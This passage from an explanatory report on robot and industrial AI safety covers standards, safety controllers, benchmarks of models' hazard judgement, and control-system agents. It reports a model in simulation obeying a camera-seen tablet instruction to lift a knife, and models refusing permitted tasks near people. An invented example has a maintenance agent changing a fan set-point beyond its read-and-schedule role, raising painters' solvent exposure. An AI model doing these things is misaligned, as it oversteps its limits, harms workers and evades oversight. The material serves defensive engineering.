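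It is also unclear whether a building site counts as the "industrial environment" the standard is written for. A separate ISO working draft defines the term as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. A fenced-off site would meet that definition, but a hospital that stays open during refurbishment might not. The draft was at an early stage in April 2026 and could change.

For the base, the closest match is the American standard R15.08, whose Type C is a mobile platform carrying an arm. Its committee chose to cover mobile robots that can plan their own routes and to exclude remotely operated ones, according to IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. A self-driving drywall robot could qualify, but a Jaibot that a worker steers by remote control probably would not. A proposed international standard, ISO 26058-1, would also exclude remote-controlled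 machines, according to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British manufacturing trade association.

R15.08 still contains two ideas that would help on any site. Under Part 1, the manufacturer documents the surroundings in which the robot is acceptably safe. Part 3, which A3 (2026) published for companies that use these robots, covers managing changes to those surroundings. On a building site, the supervisor would have to compare current conditions with the documented ones at least every morning. For the FieldPrinter, this would mean checking for new floor openings, missing edge barriers, standing water and slopes steeper than 5.8 degrees.

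A contractor that mounts a robot arm on a mobile base takes on the integrator's work, and the parts may not have been designed to protect people. Clearpath Robotics, which makes mobile bases, warns that its autonomous outdoor vehicles should not be considered safe for unsupervised use around people. It recommends a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, and notes that safety-rated sensors have to be designed into the vehicle.

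Work on rules specific to construction is at an early stage. In early 2026, ASTM International's *Task group for additive construction robot safety* (2026) invited experts to join a group working on robots that 3D-print buildings. The group plans to start with a roadmap for future standards, which may later inform OSHA guidance. In Singapore, the government agency JTC and the Japanese builder Obayashi plan to work out what makes a site "robot-ready". Until such rules exist, a contractor has to assess the arm, the base, the tool and the site together, and decide which movements need a safeguard that works even when the operator is looking elsewhere.

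## What changes when a trained model or a software agent gives the commands?

A conventional robot arm follows a path that engineers wrote and can check before it runs. A *learned controller* is control software trained on data instead of programmed with rules. It works out its movements during the job, so nobody can list them in advance. Companies therefore usually add a separate safety system with fixed limits on speed, force and space, which apply whatever the controller commands. Such a system can keep an arm out of a walkway, but it can't detect whether the arm is about to cut the wrong cable. Software agents that send commands to plant equipment pose a further problem, because what they can do depends mostly on the accounts and permissions a company gives them.

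### How an instruction becomes a movement

Recent robots often divide the work between two models. In the Google DeepMind system described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a reasoning model receives video and instructions in ordinary language and plans the steps of the task. It passes each step to a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and text into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that developers can adapt one such action model to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A robot's behaviour can change that quickly, but someone still has to measure its stopping distances before setting its limits.

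Anthropic, another AI developer, distinguishes four ways a language model can command a robot. In *direct control*, the model picks forces or torques at every step. In *programmatic control*, it writes a program that then runs the robot. In *policy control*, it gives high-level commands to an already trained controller. It can also supervise the training of a new controller and then use it. The choice affects what people can check, because an engineer can read a program before it runs, but nobody can review torques that change many times a second.

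A model can also respond too slowly to keep people safe. In its tests of direct control, Anthropic paused the simulator while the model worked out each response, because slow reactions alone would otherwise have caused many tests to fail. In a factory, people keep moving while the model responds. If it takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before the robot starts to brake, so a faster system has to trigger the protective stop.

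### The separate safety layer

In the usual arrangement, the learned controller sends a requested movement to the motors. A safety controller, which runs fixed software on its own hardware, reads the arm's position and speed from sensors and takes signals from scanners and gates. It compares these with limits that the integrator has set, and slows or stops the arm if it exceeds one. In simplified form:

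*arm may move = controller requests movement AND arm inside permitted space AND speed and force below limits AND no protective stop active*

The safety controller measures what the arm does, so it responds the same way whether the command came from a written program, a trained model or a loose wire. This works only if the controller is independent of the model. The model must have no way to change the limits, and the protection must run all the time.

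Some published descriptions leave the second point in doubt. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier generation of Google DeepMind's models, describes high-level safety reasoning and low-level functions, such as collision avoidance, that activate when needed. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but safer in a stack. The comparison holds if the holes are in different places. If the model that fails to detect a person also controls when collision avoidance activates, a single mistake defeats both safeguards. An integrator should ask what activates each function, and the same question applies to Bedrock's trained excavator control.

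Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Parada calls such a safe stop a key requirement of the standards for work beside people. But Google DeepMind states on its safety page that the models' detection of people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company also tells users in the model's data sheet, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to use it for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. A plant that uses the model to watch for people therefore still needs a safety-rated scanner or a fence.

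Automatic restarts also deserve suspicion. At the Washington bottling plant, a forklift resumed its task when its sensors stopped detecting an obstacle, although a man was under its forks. A model that processes whole camera images might detect a kneeling person whom a laser scanner misses, but before relying on it, an integrator would need to know how often it misses someone half hidden behind a pallet.

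A learned controller also makes it harder to decide how far away people should be. The arm in the earlier calculation needed 1.19 metres of separation at 1 metre per second and 2.22 metres at 2 metres per second. An engineer can inspect a fixed program to check that it keeps the arm slow near an opening. A learned controller may move the arm slowly there in every test and still move it fast when a part arrives upside down. The engineer should therefore plan for 2.22 metres, or have the safety controller enforce the lower speed.

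### A forbidden zone and a live cable

Suppose a robot arm with a cutter is removing old wiring from a building under refurbishment. The arm's permitted space covers a tray of ten cables and ends before a walkway. Nine of the cables are dead, and the tenth supplies power to the floor above.

If the controller misjudges the arm's position and swings it towards the walkway, the safety controller stops the arm before the cutter reaches anyone, as long as the engineer has allowed for braking. If the controller instead picks the live cable, the safety controller doesn't stop the cutter from closing on it, because the arm is inside its permitted space and below its speed and force limits, and no one is nearby.

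The best safeguard is to isolate the whole tray and lock out its supply before the robot starts. If one cable has to stay live, the integrator could fit the cutter with a voltage detector and let the blades close only when it reads zero. A broken detector may also read zero, so the detector should test itself against a known voltage before each cut. Both measures replace a judgement about what a cable is for with a condition that a switch or sensor can check.

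Written rules work only for hazards that someone has foreseen. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the term *semantic action safety* for the need to respect physical safety constraints in surroundings that nobody has arranged for the robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that follows a collision-free path but puts a phone in water. Engineers cannot write a rule for every such case, so developers also try to improve the model's judgement and have begun to measure it.

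### How well do models recognise physical danger?

The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which includes questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% on those questions, compared with 49% for random answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% on the whole test.

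*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. Software generated the scenarios and videos from US emergency-department records. Five people labelled each scenario and video, and the researchers removed cases where the labels differed too much. Each image comes with a limit on the robot, for example that it can lift up to 10 kg with one arm, needs both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and must leave heavier objects alone. The model has to point to the objects it may handle, and it fails if it points to any object that breaks the limit.

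| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Recognise whether the danger is severe | 88.7% correct (same three models) |
| Judge whether an action raises or lowers the risk | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
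| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Limit broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models scored lower as the tasks got closer to what a robot does. They were good at naming a danger in text, weaker at predicting how an action would affect it, and poor at applying a particular robot's limits to a picture. They made most mistakes about grippers, such as which objects would slip or turn in a simple clamp. Accuracy at recognising danger was also lower in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

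For some videos, the model had to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was up to 0.75 seconds. A walking person covers 1.2 metres in that time, roughly the separation distance of the arm in the earlier example.

Jindal and colleagues then trained one of Google's robot models on just 200 examples of images with limits. It broke the limits less often than any other model they compared, so part of the weakness seems to come from a lack of training and may shrink quickly. But the researchers made the training examples by the same method as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with photographs from a real plant. The injury cases may also be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a plant. One published example is a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth, and a model that handles it well may still respond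 badly to a jammed conveyor.

The models in the table date from 2025, and Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 does better than its predecessor and competing models at following safety instructions and noticing people. However, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, calls text-only tests a useful but limited reference, because an instruction that reads as harmless could still overload a robot arm's joints.

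Google DeepMind's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, examines decisions during a task. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, considers such tests necessary but insufficient because they do not establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. In the cable tray example, a model may have learned that live cables are dangerous but have no way to determine which of the ten cables is live.

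### Six models in control of an arm

Zhu and colleagues' RoboRisk test has models perform tasks instead of answering questions about them. It includes 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real six-joint arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous shortcut, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In some tasks, the danger appears only after the work has begun, as when a cat jumps into the basket the arm is about to fill.

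People judged whether each run was harmful, meaning that it caused harm or could have, for example if the robot carried a knife over someone's hand. The researchers ran each simulated task three times and each real one once. They then repeated the tests with LEASH, an added review system.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with review | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
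| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The figures are the share of runs that were harmful. They do not predict how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that contain a hazard.

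The review system checks the instruction before the task starts, each proposed action before it runs, and certain irreversible steps just before they happen. At each check, a second, faster model uses the current camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1. The action goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks lengthened the average simulated run from 245 to 249 seconds. An earlier version that used a general-purpose model as the reviewer took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed ten or more checks.

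The improvement is large, but the reviewer is not a safety function as the robot standards define one. It is also a trained model and can be wrong. It can end a task only at the first check. After that, it can only reject a step, leaving the main model to try something else. The only irreversible steps it covers are opening the gripper and pouring, so it would not pause a longer sequence before a cutter closed on a cable.

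Thirteen runs without harm are also weak evidence. A robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time. The 276 simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra are more informative. They would suggest a harm rate below about 1% if they were independent, but they are not fully independent because each task appears three times.

Review and fixed limits address different failures. Some of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement rather than bad decisions. Both models hit the table in physical trials, and Zhu and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Luna from the full physical test because it moved the arm unpredictably. Limits on speed and space suit that problem well, but they would not have stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from lowering a phone into water.

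In a simulated run, GPT-6.1 Sol was controlling a robot and lifted a knife instead of a ketchup bottle because a tablet in the scene displayed an instruction to do so. Such cases were rare except with the two weakest models. A key switch that gives one handset sole control of a robot does not prevent this, because the instruction arrives through the camera.

The models could also be too cautious. On the real arm, the four stronger models never safely completed two tasks near a person, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. In simulation, however, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. A robot that refuses to work beside people is safe for the moment, but a crew that needs the job done may switch off the review, just as someone may disable a scanner that keeps stopping a machine because of dust.

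### A language model that helps to write the rule

A company can also use a language model while designing the safety system and leave it out of the running robot. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, gave a language model the text of ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, and had it help to turn the requirements into a formula. The robot may work at full speed only while this condition holds, with a further margin:

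*d ≥ v × T + D*

Here *d* is the current distance between person and robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they could approach each other, *T* is the time the system takes to detect the person and decide, and *D* is a fixed allowance for braking, for example one and a half times the robot's longest braking distance. The robot slows when the person nears the limit and stops when they cross it. Two small computers run the check in parallel, so if one fails, the other can still stop the robot. No language model is involved, and while the robot is running, the same distance always produces the same decision.

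A fixed rule can still be wrong. For the arm in the earlier example, moving at 1 metre per second, this formula gives 0.26 metres for detection and 0.225 metres for braking, or about 0.49 metres in total. The ISO formula gives 0.89 metres even without its allowances for measurement errors and reach. Most of the gap arises because this formula leaves out the 0.48 metres the person walks while the arm brakes. A larger *D* would correct this, but an engineer first has to notice the omission. Huang and colleagues say that engineers must verify what the language model produces.

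Someone also has to measure the braking distance of each particular arm with its particular load, because a standard does not contain that figure. The final decision in Huang and colleagues' system follows a fixed rule, but the distance to a person comes from a neural network that finds people in camera images. If the network misses someone, the system applies the rule as if that person were not there. Huang and colleagues present their system as a path towards performance level d and do not claim to have certified it.

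### Reading, proposing and writing

Software agents can affect a plant without controlling any robot's movements. *Operational technology* means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Much of that equipment works to *set-points*, which are target values such as an oven temperature or a conveyor speed. The main official guidance on connecting AI to operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from six other countries. It is written for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its advice also suits a factory.

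An agent that only reads data can still mislead people, for example by predicting that a bearing will last another month when the bearing is about to fail. But nothing moves until a technician acts on the forecast, and the plant's own alarms still work. CISA's example of a well-monitored system has read-only access to plant data, recommends maintenance, and records its inputs and outputs.

An agent that proposes changes relies on the person who approves them. Suppose it checks 1,000 machines a week, five of which are about to fail. If it detects four of the five and raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy ones, the maintenance team gets about 24 warnings, about 20 of them false. After a few weeks, a busy supervisor may reject warnings without looking, or approve them all to clear the list. CISA therefore wants operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur,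 and warns that these errors distract staff.

When an agent writes a set-point, the equipment responds before anyone has checked it. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. These models can produce false but plausible answers, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different answers. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how such a system will behave than it is for an interlock.

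The boundary between these kinds of access can be hard to see. An agent that closes a work order in a scheduling program can restart a machine if another program treats the closed order as permission to do so. Before connecting an agent, the operator has to trace what each of its outputs sets off. A technician's padlock on the power supply still protects her, because no work order can remove it.

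### An agent with an engineer's account

In an invented example, a factory connects an agent to its control system to schedule maintenance. The agent needs vibration readings, so the IT department gives it the account of a process engineer who has moved to another site. Under the project plan, the agent reads sensor data and books repairs. But the engineer used to tune the equipment, so her account also lets the agent change set-points.

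For five months, the agent only reads. Then a fan bearing in the paint shop starts to vibrate. The next repair slot is on Saturday, and the agent has instructions to avoid unplanned stops, so it lowers the fan's set-point from 50 to 30 cubic metres of air per minute. The vibration drops, the forecast improves, and the schedule shows no problem.

The fan removes solvent vapour. If painting releases 10 grams of solvent a minute, the concentration in the booth settles at 0.20 grams per cubic metre with the fan at its normal setting and at 0.33 grams with the new one, so the painters breathe in two thirds more solvent. The control system accepts the change because it allows any value between 20 and 60. The log records the change under the name of an engineer who was 300 kilometres away.

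The agent was meant only to read and schedule, but it could do everything its account allowed. Nothing had malfunctioned, and nobody had broken in. An instruction not to change set-points would have helped only as long as the agent followed it.

Giving the agent its own account without write access is more reliable. CISA prefers the stricter approach of pushing data out of the plant network, so that an AI system can use a copy without a lasting connection back into the plant. It also asks for logs to identify AI separately from people and ordinary machines. In the paint shop, an airflow sensor that stops the spraying when ventilation is too weak would protect the painters from a bad set-point, whether a person or the agent entered it.

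The operator should also test the limit. While the fan is shut down for service, an engineer can log in with the agent's account, try to change the set-point, and confirm that the system rejects the change. This is like opening the safety gate to check that the robot stops. The operator should repeat the test whenever someone changes the account's permissions or connects new equipment.

Some companies will want agents to write set-points because doing so produces the savings. They can restrict an agent to named set-points, each with a range that is safe in every state of the plant. Limiting the size of each change is not enough, because an agent that raises a value by 1% every minute would stay within a 2% limit and still raise the value by 82% in an hour. CISA also recommends comparing readings from alternative sensors and adding points at which a person has to step in. If the AI system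 performs badly, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control requires staff who can still run the equipment by hand, and CISA warns that they may lose the skill if they rarely use it.

There is little public evidence on how such agents perform in practice. CISA says that some modern controllers already run small trained models, for example to detect anomalies, and that plants mostly use predictive models near the equipment and language models in office systems. It does not name individual plants, and its detailed business case, a system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. Its table of known risks cites no injury caused by an agent. The large studies of robot injuries cannot provide this evidence either, because their data end by 2022. An accident could also be hard to trace to an agent working under a person's name.

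### Remote access

Suppliers connect to machines from outside the plant to diagnose faults and update software, and CISA notes that some control devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. A supplier's technician in another country cannot see whether anyone is inside the robot cell, and at Ottogi SF even a man standing next to the cell misjudged whether it was empty.

A remote command should never be enough to start a robot. A switch at the cell can block remote control until a person on site checks that the cell is empty and turns remote control on. The single-point-of-control rule, which gives a programmer inside the cell sole command of the robot, has to exclude commands from software agents and suppliers' service desks as well as from the panel outside the fence.

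The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 was published before networked robots were common. Hartmann and colleagues cite their spread as a main reason for the 2025 revision, which adds requirements for cybersecurity and protection against unauthorised access. The information supplied with a robot must now cover cybersecurity, software management and the validation of safety settings. The new edition also defines a *software limit*, reflecting that many boundaries now exist only as values in a controller. Someone who can change those values can change where the robot is allowed to move without altering the physical fence.

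The safest arrangement lets remote users read the safety settings but allows only a person at the robot to change them. After each remote session, the operator can compare the checksum of the settings with the recorded one. That check is not enough after an update to a learned controller, because the robot may move differently even though every safety setting is the same. Certifying software that keeps changing is a separate problem, but an operator can at least refuse automatic updates and repeat its tests after each update before the robot returns to work.

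CISA wants every new connection to go through the plant's existing guarded entry point, where staff can approve and monitor it. It also tells operators to ask suppliers whether a device can work without a constant connection, and to agree in the contract when the operator may switch off its AI features. A robot that gets its plans from a remote server should be able to stop safely when the connection fails, and should stay stopped when the connection returns. At Christmas Creek, a mining truck regained its wireless link and then reversed into a parked truck.

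The agent in the paint shop used a valid account that the company had supplied, so protection against unauthorised access would not have helped. A security review limited to intruders will miss this kind of gap, so the operator also has to list every account that can send a command to a machine and check whether its present user needs that power.

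## How do companies show that a boundary will hold?

For a factory robot, the integrator assesses the risks, builds each safety function to a required level of reliability (its performance level), and tests the installation before anyone works next to it. The operator then has to keep it in the condition that passed the tests. The performance level calculations cover faults in the control system but not bypasses or later changes to the site, which can remove far more protection than a fault would.

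### From a hazard to a required level

In the fenced cell described earlier, an arm lifts castings off a conveyor and loads them into a machine tool. The integrator starts with ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. She writes down what the cell is for, how much space it needs, who will use it and for how long. She then lists the hazards in each task, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decides whether to reduce the risk. After adding a protective measure, she repeats the assessment, because a new fence can create a place where the arm could crush someone.

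ISO 10218 used to describe this method itself. According to Hartmann and colleagues, both parts of the 2025 edition instead require an assessment under ISO 12100, and Part 2 specifies which features of the cell the integrator must consider. The tasks she must assess include later changes to the application, software integration and reinstallation, so she has to consider possible changes, such as a new gripper, in advance.

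ISO 12100 leaves the designer to judge when the remaining risk is low enough, and disagreement over that judgement has delayed the standard's revision. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides giving France's position, reports that two drafts failed to win approval. France objects to a diagram that seems to let a designer who considers a risk "tolerable" skip the steps for reducing it. A new draft was open for public comment until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026).

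The integrator next specifies each safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the standard on safety-related control systems, lists what the specification must contain. The gate's specification would state that opening the gate in automatic mode triggers a stop and that the arm must be still within 0.5 seconds. It would also cover what happens if the power fails, how often people will open the gate, and when the arm may restart. If the specification were only "the gate stops the robot", an arm that kept moving for a full second could still meet it.

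Each function also needs a performance level. ISO 13849-1 offers a graph with three questions. Would the injury be slight and reversible, or serious? Are people exposed seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods? Could someone avoid the harm once the danger arises? The answers lead to a level from a to e:

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
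| Slight | Seldom and short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom and short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

An arm carrying a casting can kill, so the injury counts as serious. If someone opens the gate once an hour for a minute or two, which counts as seldom, and the arm moves too fast to dodge, the required reliability is level d. If the conveyor jams every ten minutes, exposure becomes frequent and the requirement rises to level e. The required reliability therefore depends on a forecast of how often the conveyor will jam.

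Avoidability is the hardest of the three to judge. According to IBF Solutions, the 2023 edition makes this easier by giving the designer five factors to grade, including how quickly the danger arises. But a young technician facing the arm has a better chance of escape than an older one kneeling with his back to it, and the designer must choose one answer for both.

ISO 13849-1 does not set levels for particular machines, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023), but ISO 10218 sets them for robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a binding table of minimum levels for common safety functions, so the integrator can look up many of them. This leaves less to argue about, but it also makes it easier to skip checking whether the cell is more dangerous than the minimum levels allow for.

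IEC 62061 is an alternative to ISO 13849-1 that grades functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as level d. Both standards can apply to one machine, for example when an integrator connects a SIL-rated scanner to a control system designed under ISO 13849-1.

### Building and testing the gate function

In the gate function, a switch detects the opening, a safety controller processes the signal, and the robot's drives stop the arm. If any of these parts fails dangerously, the arm keeps moving, so the engineer adds up their failure rates. With invented values of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the switch, 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the drives, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the level d range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

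Engineers usually reach level d with two channels, so that one can stop the arm if the other fails. They can also use a single channel with automatic testing. According to DGUV, the tests must then either run at least 100 times as often as people use the function, or run at the moment of use and still prevent the harm. For a gate that opens once an hour, testing 100 times as often means a test every 36 seconds, which only electronics can do. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) gives example circuits for all five levels, down to individual components.

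A low failure rate is not enough to earn a level, because both channels can contain the same programming mistake and a spare component cannot correct a wrong specification. The 2023 edition therefore requires a plan for preventing mistakes in specification, construction and modification. It also requires designers to minimise people's motives for defeating a safety function, so a gate interlock that people cannot work with is a design fault even if its electronics are excellent.

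*Verification* checks that the cell matches its specification, and *validation* checks that it does what people need. An engineer tests the gate by disconnecting one channel to see whether the controller detects the fault. She also opens the gate while the arm carries its heaviest casting at full speed, and times the stop. If the arm takes 0.62 seconds to stop instead of 0.5, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 19 cm closer than planned, so the engineer has to move the gate or slow the arm. Validation can also show that the specification was wrong, for instance if the arm stops as required but a clamp inside the cell keeps closing.

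Both parts of ISO 10218 contain tables that match requirements to verification methods such as inspection, measurement and document review. Hartmann and colleagues note that the table in Part 2 was binding in 2011 and is now advisory. Integrators must still verify, but they may choose another suitable method. This helps with unusual robot cells, but it also makes weak testing somewhat easier to defend.

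Some tests make sense only at the operator's site. The integrator may have built and tested the cell in an empty hall, while the plant may have a column beside the gate, a forklift aisle behind the fence and another robot within reach. During *site acceptance*, the operator's staff should repeat the stopping test, check the view into the cell from the reset button, and press each emergency stop to see which machines it affects. They should also record the results, the layout and the checksum of the safety settings for comparison in later checks.

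Companies check machines periodically for drift. If the brakes wear and the stopping time rises from 0.5 to 0.58 seconds, a person walking toward the arm gets 13 cm closer before it stops, even though every switch still works and the checksum has not changed. An inspector who only opens the gate and watches the arm stop would miss the longer stopping time.

### What the failure rate leaves out

Even at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a company with 100 such cells, each running 6,000 hours a year, can expect 0.3 dangerous failures a year, or about one every three years and four months. A dangerous failure means that the safeguard no longer works; for an injury to occur, someone must also be in the arm's way.

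To estimate how long a cell goes without protection, suppose that the gate function has one channel, that only a yearly test reveals a fault, and that faults are equally likely at any time. On average, a fault then lasts half a year before someone finds it. The share of running time without protection is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests:

*½ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 6,000 = 0.0015, or 0.15%*

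That is nine hours a year per cell. Suppose technicians bypass the interlock for 60 hours a year, a little over an hour a week.

| Cause of lost protection | Hours per cell per year | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults, tested yearly | 9 | 0.15% |
| Hardware faults, tested monthly | 0.75 | 0.013% |
| Hardware ten times as reliable, tested yearly | 0.9 | 0.015% |
| Bypass | 60 | 1% |

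With yearly tests, the cell is unprotected for about 69 hours. Buying hardware ten times as reliable would cut this to about 61 hours, while halving the number of bypasses would cut it to 39. People are also more likely to be inside the cell during a bypass, because going inside is often the reason for it. The hardware's failure rate doesn't account for how people use it. If the family's allegation about the key at Dundee is right, no calculation based on that rate would have predicted the danger to Ronald Adams.

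The model is crude, and it doesn't suit a busy gate, where the number of interlock failures matters more than the hours they last. When people open a gate every hour, the next person to open it will discover a failed interlock before the yearly test, possibly by walking towards a moving arm. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions that people use more than once a year.

The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, which describes a draft report with more flexible formulas, tells users to check that this assumption suits their system. A mechanical switch wears out with use. Suppose that 10% of one type of switch fail dangerously within 200,000 operations. If the gate opens once an hour, the switch takes 33 years to reach that number. The conveyor jams that raised the required level also wear the switch out sooner. If they occur every ten minutes, it reaches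 200,000 operations in five and a half years, and the engineer should plan to replace it by then.

### Conformity or a safety case?

An integrator who follows the standards can show that the cell meets requirements that many experts have agreed on. An inspector can check the cell against the same standards, and a firm that builds forty similar cells a year can reuse most of the paperwork. The costs are for measurement, documents and components. Conformity works best for familiar machines, whose accidents the standards committees have had decades to study. It works less well for a balancing humanoid or a driverless excavator, because committees cannot write requirements for hazards they have not yet encountered.

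A *safety case* starts from a claim and has to defend it. For the casting cell, the claim might be that the arm will not strike anyone inside the fence. Three narrower claims could support it:

- The arm stops before anyone who opens the gate can reach it. The evidence is the stopping test.
- The arm cannot restart while someone is inside. The evidence is a test of the reset procedure and the view from the button.
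- People rarely bypass the interlock, and supervisors find out when they do. The evidence is the controller's log and a count of the keys.

Standards provide most of the evidence for the first two claims. The third requires data from the plant, and an operator who has no log will find that they have no evidence for it. Much of the method's value comes from revealing such gaps. The company also has to state where the argument applies, so a safety case for the cell in one hall does not automatically cover an identical cell in another.

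Writing a safety case takes people who understand the machine, the site and the argument, and someone independent to challenge it. A small workshop may not have them. The more serious objection is that people who are paid to show that a machine is safe tend to find reasons why it is. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reached a similar finding in 2009 about a Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft's safety case had missed the fire risk, partly because those involved assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway.

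Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made, and the inquiry agreed that a careful one would have revealed the danger. But even when a conformity file is careless, someone can find the gaps by checking it against the list of requirements. For an ordinary robot cell, conformity plus a short argument about bypasses, resets and changes is probably the best use of an engineer's time. A full safety case is worth the effort where no standard fits the machine.

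### Turning an operational design domain into tests

A safety case for a machine that works outdoors needs a precise statement of the conditions it covers. "Suitable for normal site conditions" is too vague to test. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) propose a method for defining these conditions for driverless farm machines. Like earthmovers, these machines change the ground as they work.

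Companies begin by describing the use case in plain words. In one example, a tractor cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, except in rain or snow, and it must detect people. From this description, they list conditions covering the work, the surroundings, the weather and anything that moves. Separately, they invent scenarios and compare them with the list. When a scenario and the list don't match, they change one of them and compare again.

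Scenarios set in the foothills of the Alps, on a snow-covered field and in dense fog lead to three limits: slopes of no more than 10%, no snow or frozen soil, and visibility of at least 50 metres. The domain starts as all European fields and is narrowed to German fields, with one model of tractor and one implement, because collecting data on every condition in Europe would be too complex.

Under their rules, anything not on the list is outside the domain, but a listed category includes everything in it unless a narrower entry limits it. If "tractors" appears without a limit, the machine has to cope with every tractor. For conditions that change during work, they record a starting state, a trigger and an end state, such as a crop that is 70 cm tall until the cutter reaches it and 20 cm afterwards. The same form could describe an excavator digging up a road and leaving a trench.

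Engineers can turn each entry into a test. For the slope limit, they can run the machine on slopes of 8%, 10% and 12% and check that it works on the first two and stops on the third. If the tilt sensor can be wrong by one percentage point, the machine should stop when the sensor reads 9%. For visibility, they can place dummies 50 metres away in dust and measure how often the sensors detect them. Felske and colleagues also want tests outside the domain, to learn what happens when the machine ends up there.

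One of their limits shows how the method can go wrong. They exclude people two metres tall or more, because their imagined detection software could mistake a tall person for a tree. A tractor can measure a slope and stay off it, but it can't apply a height limit to someone it has classified as a tree, and a farmer can't stop tall people from crossing the field. The exclusion therefore makes the description accurate without protecting anyone. They set a better limit on people in their second example, a combine harvester. The first version of its domain allowed people in the field only inside vehicles, but the scenarios included a walker with a dog and a crowd of spectators, so they added people on foot.

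A condition belongs outside the domain only if the machine or the operator can detect it and respond in time. If neither can, the machine must be able to handle it, or a fence must keep it away. Felske and colleagues built these examples to explain their method and did not test them on a machine. They treat a domain as verified when nobody can think of another scenario that would change it, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. Incident reports from mines would be a good source of scenarios that designers have not imagined.

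### Who approves a change, and what needs testing again?

A test result applies only to the combination of machine, tool, software and site that was tested. When someone changes part of that combination, companies use a procedure called change control to decide which results still apply. The person requesting the change describes it, an engineer works out which safety functions depend on the changed part, and someone with the authority to refuse the change must approve it. The machine stays out of automatic operation until it passes the necessary tests.

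The approver should not be someone whose production target depends on a quick restart. Otherwise, the right approver depends on the change. The table shows one workable way to divide approvals.

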